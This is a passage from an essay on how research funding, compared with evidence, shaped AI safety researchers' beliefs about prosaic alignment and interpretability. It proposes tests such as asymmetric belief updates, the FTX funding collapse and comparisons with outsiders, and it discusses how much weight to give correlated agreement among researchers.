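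Treating related agendas as independent also counts the same evidence several times. If belief came first in five independent agendas, the ratio of 0.7 to 0.4 would apply five times and raise the probability of the evidence explanation to 94%. But the agendas of the turn shared a major funder, many researchers and the release of GPT-3. Five cases of belief coming first would therefore be little more evidence than one, and the probability would be much closer to 64%.

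### Tests that add more than order

An analyst can test whether beliefs respond to results that bring no money. Suppose a well-known interpretability method fails, and researchers outside the agenda lower their tractability belief from 40% to 30%, while those with interpretability grants go from 50% to 48%. The grants may explain the smaller drop, but the specialists may also know why the failure matters less than it seems. Their response to an equally surprising success would help distinguish these explanations. If they barely change their estimates after either result, they are probably well informed. If they raise their estimates a lot after the success but barely lower them after the failure, incentives become a better explanation. Redwood's researchers lowered their opinion of interpretability after their own disappointing results, though one team can't represent the field.

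Another test is whether researchers return to their earlier interests when their funding ends. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched recipients of British grants whose aims were set by the funder with recipients of grants whose aims were set by the researchers, 10,475 people in all. Those with aims set by the funder changed their research more, but both groups tended to return towards their original interests when the funding ended.

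RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports no clear evidence from Norway and Switzerland that targeted grants shifted research more than open ones did. Papers that credited a targeted grant did have a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' wider output changed much less. An analyst who looks only at papers that acknowledge a funder could therefore greatly overstate how much the funder redirected researchers.

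Whether researchers stay with a new topic or return to their old one doesn't prove why they changed. Researchers who were free to choose their topics also went back, so a return doesn't prove that someone changed only for the money. People may also stay because changing again is hard. Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) estimates from US medical research that getting a scientist to change direction even slightly takes substantial funding. A more useful test is whether people who changed topic for a targeted grant return more often than similar people who changed without one.

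FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 is the closest thing in alignment research to a clean test of whether funding changes beliefs, because the money disappeared for reasons unrelated to the research. An analyst could compare researchers who lost FTX grants with similar ones whose funding continued. The result would be harder to interpret because Open Philanthropy quickly replaced some of the money and ChatGPT came out the same month. A similar test isn't yet possible for the field as a whole, since funding for prosaic alignment work has never run out.

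A third test is whether people outside the funding network moved towards prosaic alignment at the same time as everyone else. If they did, specialist grants can't be the whole explanation. Most of the growth in conference papers came from people with no recorded link to the field's funders, but true outsiders are hard to find because funders can influence even people who have never held a research grant. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a grantmaking team's 2023 survey of people who worked in AI safety or hoped to. Sixty per cent of respondents named a programme or organisation that the team was funding, most often a university group, among the four main influences on their careers.

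Ideas can spread through the AI safety community without grants. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces their spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts, papers and prize competitions. A student funded by a government scholarship is therefore not an independent observer if she reads the same forum as the grantees.

Outsiders also have incentives. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that academics can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models and can readily publish the results. They might have taken up interpretability for those reasons alone. There would be stronger evidence that their beliefs had changed if they had moved at the same time into work that was expensive, hard to publish and unlikely to win a grant.

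### Incentives and truth

Incentives can lead people to beliefs that are true. Someone might join an interpretability team for the salary, pick up her colleagues' optimism, and turn out to be right. She may even see evidence on the job that outsiders can't. Beliefs that come from evidence can also be wrong. Cammarata, for example, now thinks that he and much of the field misread the evidence about neurons.

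Incentives change how much weight to give to agreement. If 50 researchers all conclude that an agenda is promising, their agreement is strong evidence if they examined it separately, but closer to a single opinion if they followed one funder, who had followed one adviser. In the second case, someone deciding whether to support the agenda would learn more from repeating two or three of its main experiments than from surveying all 50 researchers.
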